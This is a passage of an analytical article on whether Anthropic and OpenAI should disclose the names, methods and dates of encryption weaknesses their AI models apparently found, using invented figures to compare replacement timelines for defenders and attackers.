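Knodel argues for waiting because early commentary did more harm than the findings. Journalists and experts could have waited for the review group's statement before commenting on the lattice papers, and they would have lost only a few days. This was good advice in November, when Anthropic was about to publish and competent people were already checking its work. It is much less helpful for the undisclosed weaknesses, because nobody has announced a date for publishing them and a bank that follows the advice does not know how long to wait.

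Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took the opposite view and demanded that someone make the findings public or at least name the affected algorithms. Ethereum relies on elliptic curves, so its users have an unusually large stake in knowing which algorithms are affected. Buterin therefore has an interest in disclosure, but he is also one of the defenders who could use the information.

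Anthropic and OpenAI said in their statement that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common encryption. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose.

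Withholding the methods is easy to justify, since a working method would help attackers immediately and defenders can switch algorithms without it. The decision to withhold the dates is harder to judge. Publishing them might show rivals how quickly a model can find such weaknesses, but without them outsiders cannot check the companies' assurance that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". The companies could let outsiders check later by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the dates now.

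The case for withholding the name of an algorithm is less clear than the case for withholding a method. An organisation might have 1,000 systems, 200 of which use the weak algorithm, and staff who can replace 20 systems a week. Without the name, they may need 50 weeks to replace everything, and a vulnerable system will stay in use for about 25 weeks on average. If they know the name, they can replace the vulnerable systems first and finish them in 10 weeks, which cuts the average to about five weeks. The name is therefore most useful to defenders if an attacker already has the method.

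The name also helps attackers who don't have the method yet. Suppose it would take them 60 weeks to find the weakness if they had to search several families of encryption, but only 15 if they knew where to look. The organisation would still finish updating its ordinary systems in time. But it might also have machines with the old algorithm built into a chip, which take 40 weeks to replace however well the staff understand the problem. Publishing the name would leave those machines exposed for 25 weeks, whereas without it they would be replaced before attackers found the weakness.

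These figures are invented, but they show what the disagreement depends on. The case for naming the algorithm is stronger the more likely attackers are to know the weakness already or find it soon, and the faster defenders can fix or replace vulnerable equipment once they know. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If Chinese models really are only 90 days behind, a model as capable as the ones that found the weaknesses could exist in China before then, although its developers would still have to use it to look for such weaknesses.

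The NSA took a middle course, telling people which methods to adopt and which to look for without saying that any had become weaker. An operator who follows this advice will end up with safer encryption whatever the secret is. According to Whitehouse, about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and people with automatic updates will get it without doing anything. But an operator who cannot replace everything at once still has to guess what to replace first.

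Hints are harder to defend than either silence or officially naming the affected algorithm. An attacker who reads that a reliable source has named P-256 can start looking for a weakness at once and loses little if the source is wrong, but a hospital's technicians would have trouble getting an emergency budget based on a blog post. Large companies with their own cryptographers can act on hints, so hints help defenders with little expertise the least. Soghoian worries that these defenders will panic and break important systems by rushing to replace their cryptography.

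The name has also become less of a secret since early December. If the specialists have guessed correctly, capable attackers already have the guess and would learn less from official confirmation than they would have in November. If the specialists are wrong, defenders may be fixing the wrong systems first. Officials could correct them without revealing the right answer only by saying that P-256 is safe, which would narrow the search.

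Even with a zero-knowledge proof like Google's, the companies would have to state which algorithm they could attack, so the problem would remain. Officials could instead tell the makers of slow-to-replace equipment first, in confidence, and announce in advance when they will name the algorithm publicly. More people would then know the secret, and the lattice papers showed in November that specialists can leak a secret within two weeks.
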